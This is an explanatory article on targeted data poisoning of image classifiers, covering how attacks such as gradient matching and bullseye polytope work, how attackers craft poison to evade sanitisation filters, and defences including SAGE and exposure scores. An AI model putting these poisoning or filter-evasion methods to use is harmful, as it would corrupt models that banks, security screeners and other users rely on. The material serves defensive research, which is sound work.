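# Defending against targeted data poisoning by protecting the most exposed samples

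## How targeted poisoning works and what a defender can protect

In targeted data poisoning, an attacker corrupts a small part of a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model gives a chosen wrong answer on one or a few specific inputs and behaves normally on the rest. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a loan applicant. A bank trains a model on past applications and uses it to decide on new ones. The applicant tampers with some of the past records before training, and the resulting model approves the applicant's loan. Decisions for other people stay more or less the same, so the bank has no obvious reason to investigate.

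The past applications form the *training set*. Each has a label, which is the answer the model should learn to give. A *test sample* is an input the model receives after training, here a new application. The attacker wants the model to give one test sample, the *target*, a wrong label, the *poison class*, which here is "approve".

Targeted poisoning tampers with the training data and leaves the target unaltered, whereas an evasion attack alters the input and leaves the model alone. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes a retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's email. She cannot use evasion because she cannot edit the competitor's messages, but she can email people inside the organisation that collects the filter's training data.

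The *poison budget* is the amount of data the attacker can corrupt, expressed as a number of examples or as a share of the training set. Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, distinguish attackers who replace examples, add them, remove them or only change their labels. Experiments on images often use a budget of 1% of the training set, but a smaller one can be enough. Gupta and colleagues found a handwritten 0 that a linear classifier could be made to classify as a 4 by changing two training labels out of thousands.

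The percentage of poisoned samples is a poor measure of an attack when the size of the training set varies. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues found that even with a fixed percentage, the attack's success depended strongly on the size of the dataset. Size also matters in theory. Gao and colleagues proved that a learner can withstand the attack, and certify its predictions, if the number of samples the attacker can poison grows more slowly than the training set. If that number stays a fixed share of the training set, the attacker can drive the expected error towards 100% for some simple classes of model.

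A careful reader of the data might notice changed labels. In a *clean-label attack*, the attacker instead makes small changes to the content of the poisoned examples, and their labels still look correct to a human. Often the attacker cannot control the labels anyway. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, gives the example of malware detection, where anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform but antivirus signatures or other outside methods supply the label. Human review does not help much. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite a test in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of the poisons that altered content and left labels intact. They also cite a demonstration that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of a web-scale image collection by buying expired domains that the collection still linked to.

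Researchers usually measure an attack by its *attack success rate*, the share of attempts in which the model assigns the target to the poison class. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* that this is a stricter test than plain error. If the attacker wants a photograph of a plane to be classified as "bird" and the model classifies it as "ship", the attempt has failed.

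Xu and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the clean training data, the model's design, the training procedure and the target. Real attackers will usually know less, and their success drops sharply when they have to work from a substitute model. The assumption still makes sense for a defender, who wants to know the worst case.

### Two nested problems

The attacker has to solve one optimisation problem wrapped around another. The inner problem is ordinary training: find the model weights that best fit the training set, poison included. The outer problem is the attacker's own: choose the poison so that the weights which come out of training give the target the poison class. Xu and colleagues write it as

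$$\min_{D_p} \; \ell\big((x_t, y_p), w_*\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w_* \in \arg\min_{w} \; \ell(D_{tr}, w)$$

where $D_p$ is the poisoned data, $D_{tr}$ the whole training set with the poison in it, $x_t$ the target and $y_p$ the poison class. The loss $\ell$ measures how badly a model with weights $w$ fits some data. A small loss on the pair $(x_t, y_p)$ therefore means that the model favours the attacker's answer. Some versions, among them one that Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, set out in their survey of the field, add the loss on ordinary samples to the outer problem, so that the attacker also has to keep the rest of the model's behaviour intact.

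The poison is hard to design because it affects the target's loss only through $w_*$, the weights that training produces. To decide whether to make one pixel slightly brighter, the attacker would need to know how that change would shift the final weights, and for a neural network this means tracing its effect back through every training step. Researchers have done this for small models such as support vector machines and logistic regression, but *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) calls it intractable for deep networks.

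Even approximations can require a lot of computation. An earlier attack, MetaPoison, looks only a couple of training steps ahead, yet Geiping and colleagues estimate that it needs the equivalent of 8,893 passes through the training data. Xu and colleagues train their image classifiers for 40 passes. Using a simpler model doesn't make the exact problem easy either. Gupta and colleagues proved that for linear classifiers, deciding whether fewer than a given number of label changes would flip a target is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case in reasonable time.

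This gives the defender little protection, because an attacker does not need the best possible poison. Attackers in most of the experiments use one of three kinds of shortcut. Two of these exploit how an image classifier works. The classifier first converts a picture into a list of numbers, called the picture's *features*, and a final layer then uses those numbers to draw boundaries between classes.

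*Feature collision*, which Shafahi and colleagues introduced, uses an image from the poison class that still looks ordinary to a person but has nearly the same features as the target. Training moves the decision boundary so that this image falls on the side that matches its label. Because the target's features are so close to the image's, the target ends up on that side too.

*Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) surrounds the target with several poisons, so that the target lies near the centre of the region they enclose. A linear final layer that assigns all the poisons to one class must assign everything between them to that class too. Because the target is near the centre, the attack can still work if the victim's features differ somewhat from those the attacker used.

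*Gradient matching*, from Geiping and colleagues, manipulates the learning process. A network learns by adjusting its weights in small steps, and the gradient computed from the training examples sets the direction of each step. The poisons push the weights in the same direction as the target would if it were in the training set under the wrong label.

Han and colleagues tested all three attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 500 poisoned images among 50,000 and no defence. Across three limits on how far the attacker could alter each image, feature collision succeeded in 15–35% of trials, gradient matching in 75–100% and bullseye polytope in 95–100%. These figures are not a fair ranking because gradient matching was tested on a network trained from scratch, which is harder to poison. In the other two tests, the victim trained on top of a ready-made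 feature extractor that the attacker knew.

Attack success rates vary widely with the experimental setup. Schwarzschild and colleagues reproduced feature collision in a setting close to the original and got a 92% success rate, which fell to 51% when they added data augmentation, the routine flipping and cropping of training images. Success rates also differ widely between targets, which the averages don't show, and a defender who protects only some samples depends on those differences.

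### Targeted, indiscriminate and backdoor poisoning

Cinà and colleagues explain the three main kinds of poisoning with a classifier for street signs. In *indiscriminate* poisoning, the attacker wants the model to be wrong as often as possible, and shifts the decision boundary so that the model classifies stop signs in general as speed limits. In *targeted* poisoning, the boundary hardly moves, but one particular stop sign ends up on the wrong side of it. In a *backdoor* attack, the model learns to associate a trigger, such as a small patch, with the speed-limit class, so it misclassifies any stop sign to which the attacker adds the trigger.

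Indiscriminate poisoning is easier for a defender to detect than targeted poisoning because it damages accuracy, and NIST notes that ordinary performance monitoring usually reveals it. In an indiscriminate attack, the outer problem is to maximise error on the kind of data that training tries to fit, which directly opposes the defender's goal. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes a targeted attack as a min-min problem. The attacker and defender both want a model that fits its data well, and they differ only on what it should predict for a single point.

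Shafahi and colleagues showed that a targeted attack can succeed while barely reducing overall accuracy. They took a network that tells dogs from fish and retrained its last layer 1,099 times, each time with one poisoned image and a different target. The attack succeeded every time, and average accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%. This setting was unusually favorable to the attacker because the last layer had more adjustable weights (2,048) than there were training images (1,801), so it could fit every image, including the poisoned one. The attack was much harder when they retrained all the layers of another network, and they needed about 50 poisoned images to reach success rates of up to 60%. NIST calls targeted attacks "notoriously challenging to defend against".

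An accuracy check also misses backdoors, because clean test data do not contain the trigger. But the trigger has to appear in both the training data and the later inputs, so defenders can look for a pattern, and many backdoor defences try to reconstruct it. A list of exposed samples is less useful against backdoors. Xu and colleagues leave them out of their work on exposure because the difficulty of planting a backdoor depends largely on the choice of trigger, and much less on the properties of any one test sample.

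The boundary between attacks on "one or a few inputs" and broader attacks is not always sharp. Aghakhani and colleagues prepared poisons using several photographs of one object, and nearly half of their attempts also worked on photographs of it that they had not used. NIST also describes attacks on a whole subpopulation, such as all records that share certain features. In cases like these, a defender listing samples to protect should keep in mind that the target is an object or a group, which a single stored image represents poorly.

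### Where the defender can act

Han and colleagues assume the general case, in which the defender sees only the possibly poisoned training set and does not know the target, the poison class, the number of poisons or the method of attack. Xu and colleagues make a more favourable assumption, that the defender can train a model on data known to be clean. This is realistic for an organisation that has vetted an older dataset and takes in new material from outside, but much less so for one that scrapes everything from the web.

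One option is to act on all the training data. The defender can sanitise the data, which means finding and removing suspicious examples before training, or change the training procedure to limit the influence of any small group of examples. The defender does not have to guess the target, but must treat every example as suspect even though the attacker may care about only one prediction.

Another approach starts from the predictions. Some test samples are *exposed*: an attacker can change their predictions with less poison than other samples require. For some samples, such as a bag at an airport scanner, a wrong answer would be especially harmful, whatever their exposure. The defender puts both kinds in a *protected set* and concentrates on defending them. Xu and colleagues argue that a targeted attack leaves no trace in the overall statistics, so a defender does better to find the most vulnerable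 samples in advance. For those samples, they suggest manual inspection, checking whether several models disagree, or certified defences. This approach does not protect a target outside the protected set.

In some systems, a defender can also choose which training records to protect. In a recommender system, for example, the users whose histories make up the training data also receive the predictions. The defender can therefore work out which users are most exposed and protect them more strongly during training.

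These courses can be compared on three measures. The first is what the defender gives up in computing time, staff hours, discarded good training examples, and accuracy on ordinary inputs. The second is *coverage*, the share of possible targets that the defence protects. The third is *guarantee*, or how firm the protection is. The weakest is a lower attack success rate in tests against known attacks, and the strongest is a *certificate*, a proof that one prediction cannot change, or is correct, as long as the attacker corrupted no more than a stated amount of the training data.

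A defender can easily do well on one of these measures alone. Han and colleagues observe that discarding most of the training set can stop an attack, but the resulting model will be of little use.

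## What filtering the whole training set achieves and misses

Data sanitisation, when it works, protects every possible target at once. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, express sanitisation as choosing a *feasible set* $F$ of acceptable examples and training only on those inside it:

$$\hat{w} \in \arg\min_{w} \; \ell(D_{tr} \cap F, w)$$

As before, $D_{tr}$ is the training set, including the poison. If $F$ leaves out the poison and keeps nearly everything else, the defence protects every target with little harm to the model's performance. How close a defender can get to this depends on what they already know about the data.

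### Looking for outliers

A defender who doesn't know which examples are clean can look for unusual ones. One test removes the examples furthest from the centre of their class, which is the average of its examples. Another measures distance only along the line between two class centres, since that direction separates the classes. Other tests remove examples that lie far from their nearest neighbours, or that a model trained on all the data fits badly.

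The defender has to calculate the class centres from data that includes the poison, and enough poison will shift them. For a classifier of handwritten 1s and 7s, Steinhardt and colleagues calculated that an attacker who added 30% poison could not raise the error above about 7% if the filter used the true centres. When the filter used centres estimated from the poisoned data, their attack raised the error to 40%.

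Raw images also vary so much that poisons rarely stand out among them, so later filters work on the features that a trained network extracts. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, train a network on the suspect data and take the features of every example in one class. They subtract the class average and find the direction $v$ along which the features vary most. Each example then gets an outlier score,

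$$s_i = \big((R(x_i) - \bar{R}) \cdot v\big)^2$$

where $R(x_i)$ is the example's features and $\bar{R}$ the class average. They remove the highest scores, repeat this for every class, and train a new network on what remains.

The method works on backdoors because all the poisons share the trigger. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) explains that when a network learns to associate the trigger with a label, the poisoned examples' features resemble one another more than those of clean examples in the class. The poisoned group then dominates the direction of greatest variation. On CIFAR-10, Tran and colleagues used 250 poisons to plant a backdoor, which worked on more than 90% of the images carrying the trigger. In many cases the filter removed every poison, and the backdoor stopped working. The same calculation on raw pixels did not detect the poisons. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*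 (2025) adapts the method to models trained on program code.

Tran and colleagues could prove that the method works only if the poisoned and clean examples have sufficiently different features on average:

$$\lVert \mu_c - \mu_p \rVert^2 \;\geq\; \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

Here $\mu_c$ and $\mu_p$ are the average features of the clean and poisoned examples, $\sigma^2$ is an upper bound on each group's variance in any direction, and $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the class. The less poison there is, the further apart the groups have to be. A tenth of the poison requires a gap about three times as wide. This helps a targeted attacker, who may need very little poison.

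*Activation clustering* also relies on features. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018), Chen, Carvalho and colleagues reasoned that a network uses different features to put clean and backdoored images in the same class, so they split each class into two clusters. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out that the clustering algorithm returns two clusters whether or not the class contains poison. The defender therefore needs a further rule for deciding which clusters to distrust, and a common one is to remove the smaller cluster.

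These filters do much worse when the poisons have no obvious feature in common. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019) tested spectral signatures on backdoor poisons with no visible trigger. They specified which class was poisoned and let the filter flag 135 images from a set of 800 that contained 100 poisons. For most pairs of classes, the filter found no poisons, although picking 135 images at random would have found about 17.

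The scores were no more useful against feature collision, the targeted attack that gives an ordinary-looking image nearly the same features as the target. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) used spectral scores to pick the 100 images in the poisoned class that seemed cleanest. Of these, 87% were clean, compared with the 90% expected from a random choice.

### Using the labels

In a clean-label attack, the labels are correct and the defender can make use of them. Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, describe a case in which the attacker wants the model to classify a photograph of a plane as a frog. The poisons are pictures of frogs, correctly labelled, whose features place them among the planes. Deep k-NN finds examples whose labels disagree with their surroundings:

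1. Run every training example through a trained network and record its features.
2. For each example, find the $k$ other examples with the closest features.
3. Find the most common label among those neighbours.
4. If it differs from the example's own label, remove the example.

The choice of $k$ matters because poisons can be one another's neighbours. Suppose there are 50 poisoned frogs close together among the planes. With $k = 20$, a poison's neighbours might all be other poisons labelled "frog", so the filter would keep it. If $k$ is more than twice the number of poisons, the other poisons always make up less than half of the neighbours, and the planes will normally outnumber them. The defender doesn't know how many poisons there are, but can choose a large $k$ to be safe.

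Peri and colleagues tested the filter against 16 sets of 50 feature-collision poisons. With $k = 5{,}000$, it removed 799 of the 800 poisons and only 0.6% of the clean images. Against an attack that surrounds the target with poisons, a forerunner of bullseye polytope, it removed all 510 poisons and 4.3% of the clean images. None of the attacks worked after filtering.

The filter needs enough examples from the target's class to outvote the poisons. It became less reliable when that class had fewer than about 70% as many examples as the other classes, though Peri and colleagues largely solved this by duplicating examples from the smaller class. They also warn that the filter may fail if the poisons don't gather around the target. Gradient matching creates poisons that imitate the target's effect on training, and these don't have to be near the target.

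### Where to set the threshold

A filter ranks examples by how suspicious they are, and the defender must decide where to stop removing them. The spectral signatures defense requires an upper limit on the number of poisons and removes 1.5 times that many examples from every class. On CIFAR-10, a defender who allows for 500 poisons would therefore discard 750 images from each of the ten classes. That is 15% of the training set, and at least 7,000 of the 7,500 discarded images would be clean.

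In Deep k-NN, $k$ plays a similar role. If it is too small, a poison's nearest neighbours can be mostly other poisons with the same label, so the filter keeps it. If it is too large, a clean example's neighbours include too many examples from other classes, and the filter removes it by mistake. Peri and colleagues recommend a value between one and two times the number of examples in a class. Accuracy fell sharply once $k$ was more than four times that number.

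Han and colleagues compared several filters on four backdoor attacks and found that a filter can fail by lowering accuracy or by leaving the attack effective. FLARE cut the attack success rate from around 90% to 5–10%, but it also cut accuracy on ordinary images from about 95% to 46–55%. On three of the four attacks, activation clustering barely changed accuracy or the attack success rate, which remained at 89–94%.

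Only one of these mistakes is easy to notice. If the defender removes too much, accuracy on ordinary test data falls. If they remove too little, a targeted attack still works and accuracy looks normal. The defender can't adjust the threshold until the attack fails, because they don't know which prediction to check. (A defender who later discovers the target can use it to guide the removal.)

A defense can avoid the threshold by keeping all the data and making training less sensitive to small changes, but this has lowered accuracy considerably. Peri and colleagues tried adversarial training, which trains the network on deliberately distorted images. It stopped 98.6% of attacks but reduced accuracy from 94% to 85%. Geiping and colleagues tried differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit the effect of any one example. They could get the success rate of gradient matching below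 15% only by losing more than 20 percentage points of accuracy.

### Attackers who plan for the filter

An attacker who expects a filter can design poison to pass it. In *Stronger data poisoning attacks break data sanitization defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2021) found that common outlier tests stopped every existing attack they tried. Those attacks were not designed to evade the tests, so Koh and colleagues developed three that were.

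"Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses" describes two ways to evade filters. The first is to place the poisons in tight groups, so that each has close neighbours and passes a test that removes isolated examples. Grouping doesn't help against tests based on distance from the class centre, because a small amount of poison hardly moves the centre. For those tests, the second method adds the filter's limits to the attacker's optimisation problem and searches for the most damaging poison that the filter would still accept. Adding 3% poison raised the error of a spam classifier trained on the Enron emails from 3% to 24%, and that of a film review classifier from 12% to 29%.

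Koh and colleagues tested indiscriminate attacks on linear classifiers, but did not test whether poison aimed at a single prediction would get through. Their experiments showed that a poisoned sample does not have to look unusual on its own. They add that most of their methods also apply when the attacker targets a narrower set of predictions.

### Checking by hand

Han and colleagues cite a test that counts against human inspection as a fallback when automatic filters fail. In that test, Zeng and colleagues prepared 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, each with 10% of its images poisoned by a different attack, and had three professional annotators check each set. The annotators saw every image with its label.

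They caught 92% of the poisons in which the attacker had changed only the label and 89% of those in which the attacker had changed both the label and the image. The miss rate of over 86% came from the five attacks that altered images but not labels, where random guessing would have missed about 90%. CIFAR-10 images are very small, and Zeng and colleagues say the results might differ at other resolutions.

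The annotators also flagged 9% of the clean images. If 1% of a training set were poisoned, people with the same error rates would catch one or two of the ten poisons in every thousand images and wrongly flag about 90 clean ones.

This is also a problem for defences that compare the training data with a set of examples verified as clean. Zeng and colleagues tested one such defence against a simple backdoor. The defence found 99.95% of the poisons when all 100 reference images were clean, but 3% when one of them was a poison.

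Meta-Sift automatically selects a small clean set. It splits the data into two parts so that a model trained on one performs as badly as possible on the other, on the assumption that a model trained on clean data will perform poorly on poisoned data. The sets it selected were entirely clean under a wide range of attacks.

### SAGE

The strongest recent evidence for filtering comes from SAGE, which Han and colleagues published in October 2026. SAGE uses the poisoned samples it finds during verification as references, whereas earlier defences discarded such samples.

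The defender first trains a network to turn images into features, using CIFAR-100, a separate collection with 100 classes. At each step, the network labels some images in a batch by their similarity to the rest. This training gives images of the same class similar features, so the defender can compare images directly. An expert then examines a few images from the suspect training set. By default, SAGE uses 22 of them: two clean images from each of the ten classes and two confirmed poisons.

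SAGE compares every other training image with these 22 and gives it a score between 0 and 1:

$$\hat{g}_i = \frac{\sum_{j \in G} e^{\tau s_{ij}} \, g_j}{\sum_{j \in G} e^{\tau s_{ij}}}$$

$G$ is the set of verified images, and $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between the features of image $i$ and verified image $j$. The label $g_j$ is 1 if image $j$ is a poison and 0 if it is clean. The number $\tau$, learned in training, determines how much the closest matches dominate. SAGE removes image $i$ if its score is at least 0.5. Because there are ten times as many clean references as poisons, this happens only if the average weight of a poison is at least ten times that of a clean image.

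SAGE doesn't adjust the network to fit the 22 images, so it avoids the overfitting that such a small set would cause. It also needs little compute. Training the network took about 30 minutes on one graphics card, and checking 50,000 images took four minutes.

Han and colleagues tested SAGE on seven clean-label attacks. Three were targeted attacks without a trigger (feature collision, bullseye polytope and gradient matching), and four were backdoor attacks (Narcissus and three versions of Wicked Oddities). On CIFAR-10, SAGE found an average of at least 480 of the 500 poisons in each of the nine combinations of targeted attack and alteration limit. It removed no more than 2% of the training set, and between a third and a half of the removed samples were clean. After this filtering, feature collision and bullseye polytope never succeeded, and gradient matching succeeded at most 5% of the time.

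The table gives the results for gradient matching at the middle limit. EPIC filters out images whose effect on training is unlike that of other images. Han and colleagues also used Meta-Sift as a filter by removing the 1,000 images it ranked least likely to be clean.

| Filter | Verified examples needed | Poisons found (of 500) | Images removed (of 50,000) | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
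| None | – | – | – | 95% | 94.9% |
| SAGE | 20 clean, 2 poisoned | 480 | 897 | 5% | 89.9% |
| Deep k-NN | None, but labels must be right | 39 | 225 | 10% | 90.1% |
| Meta-Sift | None | 51 | 1,000 | 40% | 89.5% |
| EPIC | None | 60 | 20,174 | 5% | 87.9% |

EPIC matched SAGE's success rate by discarding 40% of the data. Another method, Confusion Training, left success rates between 5% and 70% across the nine combinations.

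The success rates are weaker evidence than they look. Deep k-NN left more than 460 poisons in the training set, yet the attack success rate fell from 95% to 10%. Accuracy also fell by about five percentage points, although Deep k-NN had removed fewer than one image in 200. A few of the poisons might have accounted for most of the attack's effect, but that would not explain the loss of accuracy. The filtered models probably differed from the unfiltered one in some other way that also weakened the attack, perhaps in how they were trained. Each rate also comes from only 20 trials, and an attack with a true success rate of 10% would fail in all 20 about one time in eight.

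The number of poisons found is better evidence, and SAGE is far ahead on that measure. Both of its reference poisons came from the class that the attacker had poisoned, but SAGE was probably not just recognising that class. It removed only about 270–510 clean images in total, and the class still contained 4,500.

Deep k-NN did much worse here than in the original experiments. It found 34–115 of the 500 feature-collision poisons, even though $k$ was 5,000, well above twice the number of poisons. The limits on altering the images may be the reason, since Deep k-NN can find only poisons that end up among the target's class, and it found more as the limits were loosened. In the original experiments, Peri and colleagues had also tested only sets of poisons they knew to be effective.

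SAGE was less successful outside these nine combinations. It reduced the success rates of the four backdoors from 90–94% to between 13% and 46%. On Tiny ImageNet, a collection of 100,000 images in 200 classes, Han and colleagues tested only bullseye polytope. SAGE found 126 of the 250 poisons, more than any other filter, and accuracy did not fall. The attack succeeded in six of 20 trials without a defence and in two with SAGE, a difference too small to draw much of a conclusion from.

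SAGE's main practical limitation is that somebody has to find the first poisons. Two were enough if the clean references came evenly from all the classes. When Han and colleagues chose the clean references at random, SAGE needed about five poisons and removed several times as many clean images. If 1% of the images were poisoned, an expert checking at random would need to examine about 200 to find two poisons. Geiping and colleagues' attack on ImageNet succeeded 80% of the time after poisoning only 0.05% of the images. At that rate the expert would have to examine about 4,000 images, and do so closely, because the annotators missed many poisons. Han and colleagues suggest that investigations of past incidents could supply some poisons, but those would be available only after an attack.

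Nobody has yet tested SAGE against an attacker who expects it. Han and colleagues think the most serious threat would be an attacker who made the poisons less alike, even though each would then be less effective. They also did not test what happens if one of the supposedly clean references is a poison, or how well the method works on images unlike ordinary photographs, such as medical scans.

### Do targeted attacks leave a footprint?

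Xu and colleagues argue for protecting selected samples on the grounds that targeted attacks leave "no footprint at the distribution level". If that is right, searching the whole training set is largely wasted effort.

The claim is right about overall accuracy, which barely changes. Geiping and colleagues found support for a broader version of it. They used the poisoned network's features to measure how far gradient-matching poisons lay from the centre of their class and from the target. The poisons were spread out much like clean images, and filtering by such distances worked little better than guessing.

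SAGE nevertheless found 480–496 of the 500 poisons made by the same attack. The two results are compatible because a group of poisons can lie at an ordinary distance from the centre of its class while its members still resemble one another. Comparing each image with a known poison can therefore reveal a group that measuring distance from the centre would miss. Han and colleagues also used features from a network that had never been trained on the poisoned data. The known poisons seem to have mattered a great deal, since Deep k-NN, Meta-Sift and EPIC had none and found no more than 60 of the 500.

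Targeted attacks can therefore leave traces in learned features, so Xu and colleagues' claim is too broad. Their argument for protecting selected samples should instead rest on the poisons that filters miss. Before anyone has confirmed a poison, the filters in Han and colleagues' comparison miss most of the gradient-matching poisons. Even with two confirmed poisons, SAGE left up to 20 of the 500 on CIFAR-10 and half of them on Tiny ImageNet, and it does not certify that the remainder is harmless.

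Whether 20 poisons are enough depends on the target. In Gupta and colleagues' example, changing two labels made a linear classifier read a handwritten 0 as a 4. That figure doesn't carry over directly to a deep network, both because the classifier was linear and because the attacker could alter labels. But if some inputs to a deep network are similarly fragile, a filter that removes 96% of the poison could still leave enough to change their predictions. A defender who has already filtered the data could reserve the more demanding protection for those inputs.

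## Ranking test samples by how steadily a clean model classifies them

Xu and colleagues measured how much attack success varies between targets by attacking the first 100 photographs of planes in the CIFAR-10 test set. They used gradient matching, with poison making up 1% of the training data, to try to get each plane misclassified as each of the nine other classes. For each of the 900 combinations, they trained eight models from different random starting weights. The attack succeeded 78.94% of the time on average. It worked on all eight models in 58.67% of the combinations, but on three or fewer in 17.44%.

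Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) had already seen a similar pattern in *MetaPoison* when they tried to make networks classify 20 planes as frogs. Success depended more on the particular plane than on the pair of classes.

A defender could find the exposed samples by repeatedly attacking their own model, but each attempt requires designing new poison and retraining. In *Not All Samples Are Equal* (2025), Xu, Lu and colleagues looked for scores that a defender can calculate from clean training alone. The September 2026 revision of the paper adds a second score and reports the opposite result on one dataset.

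### Two scores for steadiness

The idea comes from linear classifiers, which separate classes with a flat boundary. If a sample lies close to the boundary, a small change to the model can put it on the wrong side. Distance to the boundary is less useful for a neural network, whose boundary is complicated and changes shape throughout training. Xu and colleagues therefore look at the whole course of training. They hypothesize that easily classified samples are hard to poison.

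To measure how easy a sample is, the defender trains the same network several times on clean data, from different random starting weights. After each pass through the data, called an *epoch*, the defender records the network's prediction for the sample. *Ergodic prediction accuracy* (EPA) is the share of these predictions that are correct:

$$\text{EPA}(x_t) = \frac{\big|\{(m,n) : f_{m,n}(x_t) = y_t\}\big|}{M \times N}$$

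Here $M$ is the number of training runs, $N$ the number of epochs in each, $f_{m,n}$ the model after epoch $n$ of run $m$, and $y_t$ the correct label. The top of the fraction is the number of pairs of run and epoch for which the prediction is correct. A low EPA suggests the sample is exposed. On CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues used 100 runs of 40 epochs, so each image's score is an average of 4,000 predictions.

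A random process is "ergodic" if its average over a long enough time equals its average over all the states it visits in the long run. If training were ergodic, EPA would approach the probability that a model drawn from those long-run states classifies the sample correctly. But forty epochs from a random start are too short for this to hold, and the first epoch counts as much as the last, so in practice a sample also gets a higher EPA if the network learns it early.

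EPA requires the correct label, which a defender may not have for new inputs. The revised paper therefore adds the *dominant prediction score* (DPS), which is the share of predictions that went to whichever label was most common:

$$\text{DPS}(x_t) = \max_{y} \; \frac{\big|\{(m,n) : f_{m,n}(x_t) = y\}\big|}{M \times N}$$

Suppose a defender trains one network for 40 epochs and records its predictions for three photographs of planes:

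| Photograph | "Plane" | "Bird" | "Ship" | EPA | DPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38 | 2 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| B | 18 | 12 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| C | 2 | 38 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The two scores agree on A and B because "plane" is the most common prediction for both. Photograph C is steadily misclassified as a bird. Its EPA is the lowest of the three, so a defender using EPA would protect it first, but its DPS is as high as A's, so a defender using DPS would leave it unprotected. An attacker who wants C classified as a bird needs no poison. An attacker who wants it classified as a ship might have more trouble because the network predicts "bird" so steadily, but the bank or airport relying on the prediction gets a wrong answer in both cases.

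Steady mistakes like this are rare on CIFAR-10. Xu and colleagues ranked all 10,000 test images by DPS and checked whether the dominant label was correct. It was wrong for only nine of the top 2,000 images and 73 of the top 4,000, but for more than half of the lowest 2,000. Errors among the lowest-ranked images do less harm because the defender would flag those images anyway for their low DPS.

### The steadiest samples against the least steady

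For their main test, Xu and colleagues took the 50 images with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest from each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, roughly the top and bottom 5% of each class. They attacked every image with gradient matching eight times for each of the nine poison classes, making 72,000 attacks in total. In the plane class, the attack succeeded 47.28% of the time on the high-EPA images and 93.83% of the time on the low-EPA ones.

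Attacks on a photograph of a car with an EPA of 0.9988 succeeded 22% of the time. The success rate was 90% for a second car with an EPA of 0.6775, and 99% for a third with an EPA of 0.0275. The second car was nearly as exposed as the third, even though clean models usually classified it correctly.

EPA separated cats and dogs less well, because even the high-EPA images in these classes were easy to poison. They are also the two classes that clean models find hardest, with test accuracies of 82.66% for cats and 85.73% for dogs, compared with over 90% for every other class. Xu and colleagues suspected that a budget of 1% was simply too generous for these classes, and repeated the attack on dogs with less poison:

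| Poison budget | Poisoned images (of 50,000) | Success, high-EPA dogs | Success, low-EPA dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 96.3% | 98.8% |
| 0.75% | 375 | 96.3% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 250 | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| 0.25% | 125 | 58.8% | 95.0% |
| 0.1% | 50 | 26.3% | 66.2% |

With 500 poisoned samples, the attacker could succeed against almost any dog image, so EPA was of little use. Low-EPA dog images were more than twice as easy to poison as high-EPA ones when the attacker had only 50. EPA is therefore most informative when the attacker can add only a few poisoned samples, which Xu and colleagues think is usual in practice.

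Extra poison does not fully make up for a difficult target. In another experiment on CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues chose the ten images with the highest EPA and the ten with the lowest. Attacks on the low-EPA images succeeded 70% of the time with 50 poisons. Attacks on the high-EPA images succeeded 63.8% of the time with 500 poisons and 72.5% with 2,500, and no more than 77.5% with any budget in between.

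Filtering with SAGE left 20 or fewer poisons in CIFAR-10. That is below the smallest budget in the dog experiment, so it is unclear how exposed low-EPA samples would still be. If a weaker filter left 50 effective poisons, the dog experiment suggests that low-EPA images would remain at serious risk.

These tests all used one network design, ResNet-18. The revised paper adds a test on VGG-13, another image classifier, with two attacks and two poison classes. Each cell in this table gives the success rate for both poison classes:

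| EPA of the targets | Gradient matching | Bullseye polytope |
|---|---|---|
| High | 9.4%, 21.9% | 0%, 0% |
| Middle | 96.9%, 78.1% | 3.1%, 0% |
| Low | 100%, 100% | 68.8%, 65.6% |

The order is as expected, but the EPA that separates safe images from exposed ones depends on the attack. Images with a middling EPA had almost no protection against gradient matching and almost complete protection against bullseye polytope, so a defender can't expect one EPA threshold to suit both. The groups were also small. Every rate in the table is a multiple of 1/32, which suggests four images per group and eight attempts on each.

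### Why the final model's confidence is not enough

A much cheaper score is the confidence that the finished model assigns to the correct label. Xu and colleagues tested whether it would do just as well. They attacked two groups of planes, with "bird" as the poison class, and required the lower-EPA group to have a final confidence above 0.98:

| Group | Final confidence | EPA | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
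| High EPA | 0.9985 | 0.9955 | 46.8% |
| Lower EPA | 0.9999 | 0.9249 | 90.5% |

The model was slightly more confident about the second group, but the attack worked on it about twice as often. EPA showed a difference in vulnerability that final confidence did not.

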